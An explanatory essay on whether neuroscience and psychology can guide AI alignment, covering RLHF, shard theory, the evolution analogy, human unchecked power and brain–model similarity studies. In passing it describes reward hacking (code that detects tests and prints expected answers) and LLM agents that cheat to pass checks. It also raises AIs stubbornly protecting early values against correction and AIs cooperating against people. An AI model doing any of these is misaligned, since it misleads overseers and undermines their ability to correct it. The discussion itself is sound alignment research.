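# Whether neuroscience and psychology can usefully inform AI alignment research

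## What the dispute is about

AI alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. Some researchers think that neuroscience and psychology hold the best available evidence on how to do this. Humans are the only generally intelligent agents anyone has been able to study, and they manage, imperfectly, to live together in large societies, so whatever in the brain makes that possible might be worth building into machines. Others reply that AI systems are too unlike brains for such findings to apply, or that neuroscience moves too slowly to matter. There are several separate proposals for using these fields, and one could work even if another fails, but both sides tend to discuss them as a single proposal.

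### How a large language model is made

Most of the argument concerns large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn to predict text and are then trained further to act as assistants or agents. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers start with random weights and use an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts them to improve a score, so what the network learns depends heavily on the choice of score.

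In pretraining, the first stage, the score measures how well the network predicts text. Developers feed it web pages, books and computer code, cut into fragments (tokens) about the length of a short word. At each point the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its penalty is −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the penalty is 0.69 if p was one half and 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. Lowering this penalty over trillions of tokens requires the network to learn grammar, facts and a good deal about how people reason and behave, since all of these help it predict the next token. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it has no settled tendency to be helpful, and if given half a page of insults it will probably produce more of them.

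Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual remedy. People read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. From many such choices the developers fit a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a number r. The standard assumption is that

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

so that equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means that people choose A about 88% of the time. The LLM then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour. Some developers replace part of the human judgement with that of another model applying written principles. In either case the LLM learns to produce what the judges approve of, which is the same as what is good only as long as the judges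 can tell the difference.

Developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and the successful ones earn reward. This stage has done much to turn LLMs into agents that can work through long tasks. It also rewards anything that passes the check, including a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers without doing the work, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

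Developers choose texts, judges, tasks and a reward function (the rule that scores behaviour during training), then examine the result. Nobody writes a goal into the weights at any stage.

### How the two fields parted

Neural networks began as models of the brain. The National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024) begins its history with the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early learning machine. The link to brain research is even clearer for the convolutional networks that later dominated computer vision. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single cells in the visual cortex from 1959 onward, Kunihiko Fukushima based a network on their recordings in 1980, and by 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues had a practical version that classified handwritten digits.

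In reinforcement learning the traffic ran both ways. Temporal-difference learning is a method by which a program improves its forecasts of future reward. After each step it computes an error,

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where V is the reward it expects from a given situation onward, r is the reward it has just received, and γ is a number slightly below one that discounts the future. If things turn out better than forecast, δ is positive and the forecast goes up. Computer scientists had this rule, with some help from psychologists' work on conditioning, before neuroscientists noticed that certain dopamine neurons respond in much the same pattern. Adam Marblestone of Convergent Research, writing in the magazine Asterisk, treats DeepMind's Atari-playing system of 2013 as perhaps the high point of optimism about the brain as a guide. That system learned from reward errors of this kind and also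 rehearsed stored moments of earlier play, much as the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, replays past experience.

In 2019 the computer scientist Rich Sutton called it the "bitter lesson" that simple, general methods with enormous computing power and data beat systems built around people's own ideas, whether those came from the brain or elsewhere. By around 2020, on Marblestone's account, many in AI had accepted it. Scaling laws showed language models improving predictably as developers added data and computing power, and the transformer, the network design behind those models, owed little to the brain, though that is open to some dispute. Murray, in *The promise of NeuroAI*, credits neuroscientists with discovering the attention mechanism at the transformer's core, which computer scientists later rediscovered and popularised. He also quotes the cognitive scientist Sam Gershman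 for the sceptical view that engineering problems will always constrain algorithms more tightly than facts about brains do.

*Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022) called for investment in NeuroAI, research that uses findings about brains to build or understand AI, or uses AI to understand brains. The 27 people who wrote it included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, both pioneers of deep learning. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience*, people then argued on Twitter about how much AI had taken from neuroscience and how much it should take in future.

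Renato Duarte, a researcher at the University of Coimbra, tried to settle the historical half of the dispute by analysing citations between the fields. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), he concludes that the connection is real and growing, but narrow. Neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, while much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts, which suggests that AI researchers draw more on older ideas than on recent discoveries. One of two replies in The Transmitter objects that citation graphs may underestimate the debt, because people also carried ideas between the fields. The objection has some force, since Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, took a doctorate in neuroscience before founding it, and citations don't record the ideas he brought with him. The other reply points to the rising number of brain-inspired AI papers. This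 is weaker evidence, because AI research has grown so fast that these papers could still be a shrinking share of it. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has worked at Google Brain and Meta, comes with a forecast that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and that neuroscience may still have something to teach AI, but only in the long term.

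It isn't obvious how much this history matters for alignment, because it is mainly about what made machines better at seeing, playing and writing. Marblestone divides AI research into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and thinks engineers have largely mastered the first two without the brain's help. He considers training signals, the losses and rewards that determine what a system learns to do, badly underexplored. If he is right, the bitter lesson was about how machines learn and leaves open what to teach them, which is the question alignment researchers care about. A sceptic can answer that hand-built rewards may be superseded, as hand-built vision systems were.

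### Four kinds of help

The most ambitious proposals would copy parts of the brain's design in AI. The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026) argues that a small set of wants keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system in biological brains, and that AI safety might borrow this arrangement. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has a more detailed version. He divides the brain into a part that learns and a "steering subsystem" of mostly innate structures that supplies drives and rewards. He hopes to find the source of human social instincts, such as sympathy and the wish for approval, in the steering subsystem.

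Researchers might also use brains as a source of data rather than try to understand the mechanism. They would record brain activity and train an AI system partly on the recordings, hoping that its internal representations come to resemble human ones. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for such research, proposes this, along with digital twins, which are models trained to reproduce the recorded activity of a particular brain, brain area or animal.

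A more modest claim is that neuroscience can supply methods. Neuroscientists have spent decades trying to work out what groups of brain cells do by recording from them, damaging some and stimulating others. People who study the insides of AI models face a similar problem under far better conditions, since they can read and change any value in the network. Mineault and colleagues cite interpretability methods with roots in neuroscience as a case where the field has already helped AI safety.

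Finally, psychology can help researchers understand the people who supervise AI. RLHF trains models on human judgements, including mistaken ones, and Mineault and colleagues note that people's mental shortcuts leave them open to manipulation. Experiments on when raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one could improve training whether or not LLMs resemble brains.

So an objection to one kind of help need not apply to another. If transformers work nothing like the cortex, that would be a serious problem for copying a brain design, a smaller one for using brain recordings as extra training data, and no problem for studying raters. The complaint that people are biased and violent is an argument against copying them, but it is also a reason to study them as supervisors. A complete connectome of the human brain (a map of its neurons and their connections) may be a long way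 off, while an experiment on raters can be finished in weeks.

### What exactly would carry over

A transfer claim is a claim that something found in brains or people is also true of an AI system, or that engineers can build it into one. To judge such a claim, we need to know which level of description it applies to. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished the problem a mind solves (the computational level), the procedure it uses (the algorithmic level) and the physical parts that run the procedure (the implementation level).

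Birdsong, which Marblestone uses to illustrate how brains generate their own rewards, shows the difference between a problem, a procedure for solving it and the physical parts that carry it out. A young songbird's problem is to learn to sing like its tutor. Its procedure is to store a memory of the tutor's song, practise thousands of times, compare each attempt with the memory and adjust. The physical parts include dopamine neurons, whose firing tracks whether a note came out closer to the tutor's version or further from it. An engineer could run the same procedure on a computer chip without dopamine, so the fact that chips have no neurons does not refute a claim about algorithms. But two systems can solve the same problem with different procedures, as a child and a pocket calculator do when they add.

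The same example shows why copying from the upper levels is risky. When the bird sings to a mate, the circuits that produce the error signals suppress them, and the learned performance stays fixed. A designer who copied only "match the tutor" would miss this. Mineault and colleagues argue that it is very hard to forecast which properties of the brain are critical for safety, so copying the computational or algorithmic level alone may leave out something crucial. They also expect simulating everything at the implementation level to be many years away and computationally wasteful. They recommend working at all the levels together, which is sensible but does not help a funder who can afford only one.

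"Safety" needs dividing up as well. Mineault and colleagues use a scheme that DeepMind researchers proposed in 2018:

- Robustness is coping safely with unexpected inputs, whether by performing well, by failing gracefully or by registering uncertainty.
- Specification is getting the intended behaviour defined correctly, so that the system does what people mean and not merely what they said. Reward hacking is a failure of specification.
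- Assurance is being able to check that the system works as intended, for instance by examining its internals or monitoring it in use.

Alignment is mostly a matter of specification, but it also involves robustness because it must hold in untested situations, and without assurance nobody would know whether it had succeeded. An agent can be very robust without being aligned, for example if it steals passwords flawlessly on computers it has never encountered. A finding that brain data make an image classifier harder to fool is therefore a result about robustness, and gives little reason to expect that brain data would make an agent honest.

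### Conditions for usefulness

For a brain design to help with alignment, four things have to be true.

1. The human property is worth having in a machine.
2. Researchers can find out what produces it.
3. It transfers, so that what produces it in people produces something close enough in an AI system.
4. The finding arrives in time to affect the systems that matter, and using it removes more danger than it adds.

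The design has to clear all four of these separate hurdles. Someone who gives each a 70% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole design about 24%, well below their confidence in any single step. It may well be worth pursuing anyway, given the stakes. Other kinds of help depend on fewer assumptions. A method for examining networks only has to work on AI models, which researchers can test today, and knowledge about raters does not have to transfer to a machine at all.

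Advocates concede much about each hurdle. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that people wage war and favour their own group, so they propose copying only some human traits, such as robust perception and the capacity for cooperation. This assumes that the good traits can be copied without the bad ones, but sympathy and favouritism might depend on the same mechanisms.

As for finding the mechanism, Marblestone admits that Byrnes's hypotheses about social instincts are not fully worked out, and that testing them without a better map of the brain would be "something of a fishing expedition". Neuroscientists also disagree about what would count as success. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that they are divided over whether large models that predict brain responses will help explain how brains work. A model that predicts without explaining could still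 provide training data, but it would be of little use to someone who needs a reward rule to copy.

Marblestone is blunter than many critics about whether findings about the brain transfer to AI. Byrnes expects general AI to come from a brain-like design, not from LLMs. Marblestone thinks Byrnes's model would have little bearing on AI safety if LLMs turn out to be sufficient, as some researchers expect. He adds that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain is steered might not generalise to an artificial superintelligence.

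The remaining objections are that the research may take too long and may be dangerous. Marblestone expects the brain-mapping projects he has in mind to produce results in "the 2030s and beyond", which is too late on some forecasts of AI progress. The research may be dangerous because knowledge of how brains learn can make AI more powerful as well as safer. Zador and colleagues wanted NeuroAI to accelerate progress in AI, whereas Mineault and colleagues prefer approaches that improve safety without drastically increasing capability. Gains in safety and capability may be hard to separate in practice. For example, a reward scheme that let a machine learn as efficiently as a child would appeal to AI developers even if they had no interest in the sympathy it was also meant to instill.

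## The argument that humans are the only working example

Before anyone picks a brain circuit to copy, there is a more general reason for alignment researchers to study people, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope put forward in 2022. Set out in premises, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People reliably come to care about things in the world, such as their families, friends and dogs, and not only about their own pleasant sensations.
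2. A process within each person's lifetime produces this caring.
3. A process that certainly exists and works is better evidence about how intelligent systems acquire values than abstract speculation about ideal agents.
4. So alignment researchers should study how people come to have values, and return to the question whenever they learn something new about learning.

The reason to look within the lifetime is that a genome can't contain a description of anybody's sister. It can supply a brain that learns and some fairly crude rewards, such as for food, warmth or a friendly face. Love for a particular sister has to develop from these and from living with her. Some alignment theorists had asked how to make a mathematically idealised agent, with enormous computing power, value something definite such as diamonds. Turner and Pope saw little reason to think that answers about such an agent would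 carry over to a mind somebody could build. People do come to value real objects, so the question of how they do it at least has an answer.

This argument doesn't require people to be good. Turner hoped to understand how people form values well enough to build an AI that makes diamonds or presses green buttons forever, though in practice he would want one with humane purposes. A miser is as useful as a saint for studying that process. But people who call humans the working example of alignment often also mean that the process turned out well, which is a stronger claim and needs a separate defence.

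Turner and Pope's own attempt to use the human evidence is shard theory. Turner was then a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) illustrates the theory with a smile. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre becomes active. The brain assigns credit to the thoughts that led there, perhaps a decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke, and strengthens them so they come up more readily in similar situations. After many such events the person has a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. In this case the shard is a tendency to seek out friends. On this view a person's values are a collection of shards, which would explain why most of us do more for people we can see than for strangers far away. The account is plausible, but its defenders have admitted that they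 can fill in only parts of it.

### Aligned with what?

Writers on this subject have considered at least three things that humans might be aligned with. A person is aligned with her genes if she acts in ways that spread them. She is aligned with other people if she acts in their interests even when she could get away with not doing so. And she is aligned with her own earlier values if she still pursues them after she has become more capable and her circumstances have changed.

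Developers want something slightly different from all of these, since they want a system to pursue someone else's intentions. Parents may be the closest comparison. They deliberately try to pass on their values and supervise their children closely for years, yet their grown-up children quite often disagree with them about religion and politics.

### Genes

Natural selection favours traits that increase an organism's inclusive genetic fitness, which is its success at passing on copies of its genes, including those carried by its relatives. Hunger and sexual desire served fitness well among our ancestors. But even after a very long period of selection, humans did not evolve a desire for fitness itself, and they invented contraceptives so they could have sex without having children. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take this as a warning that developers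 who select hard for friendly behaviour may also get a system that wants something else.

This argument is central to their 2025 book, and AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* presents it under the heading "You Don't Get What You Train For". Soares illustrated it with food on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Our ancestors' taste for sugar and fat led them to eat healthily, given the food available. Then people invented Oreos and Doritos, and the small gap between what they wanted and what was good for them grew large.

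Pope (2022), in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, replied that this compares AI training with the wrong thing. Selection affects values only indirectly, by acting on genes, which build a learning system with reward circuitry that forms values from a person's experience. AI training adjusts the network itself, so it is more like a person learning from experience than like selection. Pope added that there are billions of people, each with a slightly different brain and upbringing, whereas the human species evolved once. Researchers can also observe human learning now and intervene in it, while much about the pressures on early humans is guesswork.

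His most interesting point is that selection could not have produced a desire for genetic fitness, however strong it was. No ancestral human had the concept, so people could not vary in how much they cared about it, and selection cannot favour a trait that doesn't vary. A language model, by contrast, has been trained on a great deal of text about honesty and kindness before anyone starts to reward it for either.

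Pope put about 60% of the weight on evidence from human learning, 4% on evidence from evolution, and 36% on everything else, including economics and results in machine learning. He said he had not considered these figures very deeply.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, went further and denied that contraception shows a trained system misbehaving in a new setting. He argued that a modern woman and her distant ancestor are two separate training runs in different environments, rather than one learner trained on the savannah and then moved to a city. He also estimated that a brain making two updates a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion of them in the time selection takes to make one, and selection never corrects a learner who is going astray. Pope thinks no sane developer would set up training that way.

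Byrnes accepts much of this but makes the same warning without relying on evolution. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he imagines a demigod called Ev who designed human beings 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high genetic fitness. She wrote their learning algorithm, chose their innate drives, tested the result in Africa and found that it worked. She then left, and returned in 2025 to find people taking Ozempic to suppress the hunger she gave them and exploring video games instead of the countryside. Nobody was bidding their life savings to be a sperm donor. In this story Ev corresponds to the programmers and a human lifetime to AI training, as Pope wanted.

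Pope's point about separate training runs is weaker against this version, because people made the new environment themselves by accumulating inventions. An AI that could invent things might similarly change its own circumstances and those of its successors. The better reply is that developers could watch and correct an AI as it runs, whereas Ev ignored her creation for 100,000 years. Byrnes agrees that this would put developers in a very different position, but he is not much reassured, because he expects pressure to let AIs work things out without detailed human understanding or approval.

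Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, denies that evolution failed to align humans with reproduction. He measures success by the number of copies of human genes, and on that measure humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical species of great ape. He argues that if intelligence regularly turned creatures against reproduction, we should expect to find the ruins of intelligent species that stopped reproducing, and we don't. He concedes that our own existence biases the sample, since we wouldn't be here if our ancestors had failed.

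Commenters on Cannell's essay objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to total numbers. A gene that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than others will spread, possibly until the species dies out, even if each copy also makes everyone in the population reproduce slightly less. By this standard, people who could have five children and choose to have one are not doing what selection favours. Cannell thinks the choice of measure doesn't matter as long as humans have not scored zero. One commenter added that the world fertility rate, at 2.3 children per woman, was still above the replacement level of about 2.1, and that groups with more children would eventually replace the rest.

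Cannell's standard for success is too low for alignment. He treats human extinction as the AI equivalent of a score of zero, so his argument, if it works, gives reason to expect that humans will survive, but not that an AI will do what its users intend. Still, critics of the evolution analogy are right that people have drawn too much from it. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a post written after the 2025 book, accepts that a process which selects for one thing can yield agents who pursue another, but argues that nothing stronger follows. The post also points out that most people do want descendants who resemble them, which is what spreading one's genes amounts to. A commenter there judged the human record much better than chance but much worse than the best possible, which seems about right and makes the record a poor basis for confidence in either direction.

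### Other people

Kindness between equals is weak evidence of concern for others because equals can retaliate, so a better test is how people treat those who can't. Parents have almost total power over a baby, and most of them give up sleep, money and a large part of their lives for it. Some people care enough about animals to stop eating them. Many more love their own dog and eat other animals without much thought, so people's concern for the weak is real but often narrow.

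Rulers whom nobody could remove are the closest thing history has to an experiment with unchecked power. Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot each caused the deaths of more than a million people. George Washington gave up command of his army in 1783 and the presidency in 1797, and his contemporaries admired him for it partly because it was so unusual.

This evidence has flaws. People who fight their way to the top are not a random sample, so some of their cruelty may predate their power. Dictators also have reason to fear a coup, and a ruler who felt safe might be milder or worse. Good records of people acting without any consequences are scarce, since being recorded can itself have consequences. Psychologists have a small-scale version, the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. Many players share and many keep everything, but the sums are usually small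 and the players know they are in an experiment.

Turner and Pope's side finds the variation in human kindness encouraging. Finding the kindest person in a thousand takes about as much selection as ten yes-or-no choices, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and that person may be a good deal kinder than average. If so little selection makes such a difference, researchers who understood what produces kindness in people could perhaps take it much further. But the kindest of a thousand people in ordinary life might not be the kindest if given command of an army, and differences among humans don't show how far kindness can extend beyond the human range.

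A deeper difficulty is that much good human behaviour may come from social pressure rather than from people's own minds. *Alignment is social*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes the basic alignment problem of human societies as getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. Courts, gossip, employers and police all address that problem. If they are the main reason people behave well, a faithful copy of a human mind that could escape them could not be relied on to behave well, and alignment researchers would do better to study the institutions.

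In a box headed "Are Humans Safe?", the roadmap by Mineault and colleagues addresses the objection that humans make a bad model. It agrees that a naive copy of the brain's design would reproduce our weaknesses along with our strengths. Copying an exemplary person, such as Gandhi, would not resolve the objection either, since a small error in the copy or different experiences could change how it behaves. Even identical twins can lead very different lives. Mineault and colleagues would therefore copy only selected traits, and they expect this to be easiest at the level of problems and algorithms.

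Selective copying is a good answer for a property like robust vision, which has no obvious connection with cruelty. It is less convincing for the other main example, cooperation. Armies are among the most cooperative human institutions, and an AI that is very good at cooperating could work with other AIs against people. A designer would also need to control whom the system cooperates with, and humans are not a reassuring model for that.

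### One's own earlier values

Turner and Pope's argument is strongest when alignment means staying true to values one already has. Pope imagines a button that would give a person the greatest possible pleasure but also kill a member of their family. He thinks most people would not press it. Someone who grew up loving dogs would also be unlikely to abolish dogs if given vast power. In both cases, learned values survive a change in circumstances and aren't replaced by a search for reward. Pope adds that he is not calling humans "inner aligned". A person who doesn't press the button is failing to maximise the reward that shaped her, which is the same failure that worries people about AI, although most of us are glad of it in this case.

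These are thought experiments, and the real-world evidence is more mixed. Drug addiction is common and often overrides values a person once held dear. Byrnes agrees that people can decline cocaine within one lifetime, but he sees a different pattern over the longer run, with ice cream, television, social media and fentanyl all triggering our innate drives more strongly and directly than what came before them. He suspects that our attachments to one another have lasted mainly because nobody has yet found a good way to imitate human company, and he worries about what AI companions will do.

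Even where human values are stable, developers might not want the same stability in a machine. People resist attempts to brainwash them and do not let others switch them off. An AI that protected its early values as stubbornly would be safe if those values were right, but very hard to correct if they were slightly wrong. Developers should therefore be most careful about copying this stability, even though it is the clearest sense in which humans are aligned.

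### Whether the evidence can be put to use

Readers often responded impatiently to Turner and Pope's claim. One critic compared it to announcing that nuclear forces contain a wealth of untapped energy, which is true but doesn't help anyone who lacks a reactor design. Defenders answered that people have been trying hard to harness nuclear forces, while hardly anyone in alignment had looked closely at how people come to have values. Most researchers had noted that AIs differ from humans and had not pursued the question further.

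The two sides then argued about whether studying birds had helped people invent aircraft. Wilbur Wright said that watching birds twist their wingtips gave the brothers their method of steering an aircraft. About 40 years after the first flight, Orville said that they had learned nothing useful from birds. These conflicting accounts make the example weaker evidence for both sides, though it does show that a working example can motivate engineers without showing them what to build.

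Later proposals have been more definite. Byrnes wants to reverse-engineer human social drives (*Social drives 1*). *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* urges researchers to find out why we trust some people instead of taking that trust for granted. Turner and his collaborators looked for shards in a small neural network that steers a cartoon mouse through a maze towards cheese. Turner considers the results strong evidence that such networks learn several goals, which different situations activate. This may be the most practical way to use the human evidence, because the hypothesis came from thinking about people but was tested on a machine. The test would have been just as informative about the network if the hypothesis had been wrong about people.

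A more philosophical objection is that the match between human values and human behaviour needs no explanation. We infer what humans value from what they do, so the two will naturally match. The critic who made this point compared it to a magician who asks you to take any card, looks at it, and announces that it was the card he had in mind, which leaves no trick to work out. Similarly, if we call common behaviour good and treat rare bad behaviour as an exception, any society that survives will seem to have aligned its members.

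This is a serious problem for the claim that human development turned out *well*. Answering it requires a target that can be specified without looking at the result. Defenders say brain research can supply one, because neuroscientists can find out what the innate reward system responds to and compare that with what adults value. The critic replied that we still wouldn't know that the reward system was aiming at anything. That seems correct, but the premise that people come to care about things in the world doesn't depend on any such aim. The premise can also be tested. However we described people's values, it would be false if they generally pressed Pope's button, or lost interest in their children as soon as a drug could supply the same feelings.

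### Whether people are still the only example

In 2024, Mineault and colleagues described humans as the only known agents capable of general intelligence. That claim is now hard to maintain, because LLM agents work through long tasks in many fields. These agents are also cooperative in most settings, in that they usually do what their users ask and refuse many requests to help with serious harm, although they sometimes cheat when passing a check is enough to earn a reward. Researchers therefore have a second kind of mind to study, whatever one thinks of its inner workings.

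*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that a broad analogy may have been a reasonable guide to AI in 2005, but direct observation of AI systems is now a better one. It compares the analogy to the fact that most wars kill fewer than a million people, which is useful for guessing about a future war but nearly worthless for estimating the casualties of one already under way. The post makes this argument against the evolution analogy, but it also applies to human lifetimes. One commenter on the post ranks the human lifetime above evolution as a comparison, and experiments on actual LLMs above both. Pope also added a note to his 2022 post saying that the weight he gives to different evidence had shifted "quite a lot" towards results in machine learning.

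Soares told Clearer Thinking that AIs' current helpfulness probably won't carry over to the future, for the same reason that a taste for sugar stopped being healthy. He has a point, since an assistant that behaves well under supervision and with little power hasn't shown how it would behave with the unchecked power that rulers have abused. But anyone who treats each strange or deceptive act by an AI as a sign of trouble ahead should also take some comfort from the many times AIs do as they are told.

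Someone who favours the human evidence could answer that LLMs are not independent of it, because they learned from human writing and their cooperativeness may largely come from ours. Even so, the reasons Pope gave for preferring human lifetimes to evolution now favour LLMs over humans. Researchers can compare a great many models and training runs, and they can repeat a run with a single change, which nobody can do with a childhood. But the human record is longer. We have watched people learn continuously for decades, live through changes in technology and gain power over one another, and LLMs are too new for anyone to know how those experiences would affect them.

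## How deep learning systems differ from brains, and which differences matter

Even someone who accepts that people are good evidence about minds can doubt that the evidence applies to machines that work so differently. Critics often make this point by listing differences, such as that a language model has no body. Against a particular lesson, the objection goes like this:

1. AI systems differ from brains in some respect R.
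2. The proposed lesson depends on R.
3. So the lesson fails for AI systems.

Critics who reject a lesson from neuroscience or psychology because deep learning systems differ from brains have to show that the difference matters for that particular lesson. Pointing out a difference is not enough, because any two things differ in countless ways. Sometimes it is easy to show that a difference matters. For example, a drug that calms people by binding to a receptor holds no lesson for an LLM, which has no receptors.

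It is usually hard to tell whether a lesson from neuroscience or psychology depends on a feature that deep learning systems lack, because that requires knowing the mechanism behind the lesson. Nobody has a full account of how sympathy works in people, for example, so neither critics nor advocates can show whether it depends on having a body. This is a bigger problem for advocates, because they want to build something. But even when a lesson does depend on a missing feature, it fails only if engineers can't supply that feature. LLMs lack an innate wish for approval, for instance, and some researchers propose to give them something like one.

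### The main differences

**Learning rule.** LLMs learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to the network's error. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W to get z = Wx. If δ is the error signal for z, the weights change in proportion to δxᵀ, and the layer below receives the signal

δ(below) = Wᵀδ × f′(z(below)),

where f′ is the slope of that layer's response and the multiplication goes unit by unit. The term Wᵀ is the same table of weights used in reverse. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, lists this among the reasons why backpropagation seems biologically implausible, since synapses generally carry signals one way and nothing obvious would keep a matching set of return connections. On the traditional picture, a synapse changes according to the activity of the cells it joins, while chemicals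 such as dopamine broadcast a general signal of success or failure to large groups of cells.

A recent experiment has narrowed this gap. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences describes how Mark Harnett's team linked eight to ten neurons in a mouse's brain to a visual display, and gave the mouse a sugary reward when some of them became more active and others less. Because the researchers had set up the link, they knew which way each neuron had to change. The mice learned the task within a week. The two groups of neurons received opposite error signals at their dendrites, the branches where cells take in signals, and the mice failed to learn when the team suppressed these signals. So individual neurons in the cortex do receive their own corrections, although the cortex may not compute them by backpropagation. *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max,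 Jaras and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of cortical circuits that implements backpropagation, which is evidence that such circuits could do this but doesn't show that they do.

Much of what alignment researchers want to learn from studying people doesn't depend on the learning rule. Shard theory, for example, mainly requires that rewarded thoughts become more likely, which can happen in both brains and deep learning systems. But the same rewards are usually compatible with many motives, and the learning rule may influence which of them a learner ends up with, though nobody knows how much.

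**Training data.** A 13-year-old may have encountered about 100 million words, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), whereas Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. The paper calls this a gap of three to four orders of magnitude, but its figures give a ratio of about 150,000 to one. DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens.

The kind of data differs too. A child hears words from people who are in the room, want things and react to what the child does. An LLM is trained on finished text by strangers, including far more about moral life than anyone could read in a lifetime. So it probably has more information than any child about what people value, but findings about how a few vivid experiences create a lasting attachment may not apply to it.

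Innate brain circuits generate much of a person's reward, and they can respond to private thoughts. An LLM's reward comes from judges and automatic tests, which mostly score what it writes or does. This difference is a strong reason to doubt that LLMs will by default become kind in the same way people do. It is not a good objection to proposals for changing the reward.

Developers normally use backpropagation to train an LLM but not to update it during use, so a conversation leaves its weights unchanged. The model can still draw on whatever is in its input, including notes from earlier sessions. People, by contrast, keep learning throughout their lives. Evidence about how they keep or lose their values over decades therefore has little relevance to a model with fixed weights, but it would become relevant if developers let models go on learning.

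Unlike a brain, an LLM has no body that can starve or be injured. Whether this matters for sympathy depends on how sympathy works. If we feel for others by reusing the machinery that registers our own pain, a system without pain lacks the machinery it would need. If sympathy is closer to an innate response to a cry or a frightened face, a designer might be able to build it into a system without a body.

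**Speed.** Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while computer chips go through more than a billion cycles in that time. This difference has little bearing on a system's goals, but it matters a lot for supervision. Gossip and courts work at roughly the pace of the people they keep in line, and they would struggle with an agent that does a week's work overnight. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that operators can pause a digital computer or slow its clock, an option supervisors don't have with people.

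Deep learning models can be copied, unlike brains. Moonshot AI, for example, announced in *Kimi K3* (2026) that it would release the full weights of its 2.8-trillion-parameter model, which would let anyone with enough hardware run a copy. Much good human behaviour depends on there being only one of each person, so that others can recognise a cheat and refuse to deal with him. Punishing one copy of a model may not affect the others. Lessons about reputation and deterrence therefore transfer badly to models, but copying doesn't affect lessons about how rewards shape desires.

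### Whether better models are more like brains

These differences would matter less if AI systems arrived at the brain's solutions anyway. Vertebrates and octopuses evolved similar eyes separately because they faced similar problems, and brains and neural networks could develop similar solutions for the same reason.

The largest study in favour of this idea is by Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*. They used brain scans of four people who had looked at thousands of photographs. They showed the photographs to 594 vision models and gave captions of them to 36 language models. For both brain and model, they then asked which pictures produced similar responses, and compared the two patterns of similarity using

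CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L)).

Here K is a table of how similarly the model responds to each pair of pictures, L is the same table for the brain, and HSIC measures how much two tables agree. The result is 1 if the tables match apart from their scale, and 0 if they are unrelated.

Models that did better on standard benchmarks were also more similar to the brain. The correlation was 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models, so benchmark scores account for about 79% of the variation in brain similarity among the language models and 28% among the vision models. These correlations are possible even if all the models are quite unlike brains, as long as the better ones are slightly more similar.

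Shen and colleagues also followed some models through training, and found that the language models' similarity to the brain levelled off about 10% of the way through, before much of their improvement on tests. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards high performance. That is possible, but the order alone doesn't show it, because anything a network learns early will come before its later improvements, whether or not they depend on it.

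Other work supports some convergence. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) found that vision networks with very different designs, tasks and training data share a set of underlying dimensions, and that these shared dimensions best match human brain activity. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of them had little effect on its similarity to the brain. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) used an intervention, which is better evidence than a correlation. It trained BERT, an older language model, to match brain recordings poorly while keeping its ability to predict text, and the model became worse at other linguistic tasks.

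The evidence that deep learning systems differ from brains is at least as strong as the evidence that they are similar. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared vision models with recordings from neurons in monkeys. More accurate models matched the neurons better up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs. Above that, more accurate models matched them worse. A 2023 model with better-than-human accuracy matched the neurons no better than a small model from 2019. Part of the reason seems to be that the most accurate models use backgrounds and watermarks that people ignore.

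Both teams drew on the same public library of vision models, so the choice of models probably doesn't fully explain their disagreement. They compared the models to different brains and used different measures of similarity. A single correlation across hundreds of models can also be positive even if the trend reverses among the best of them.

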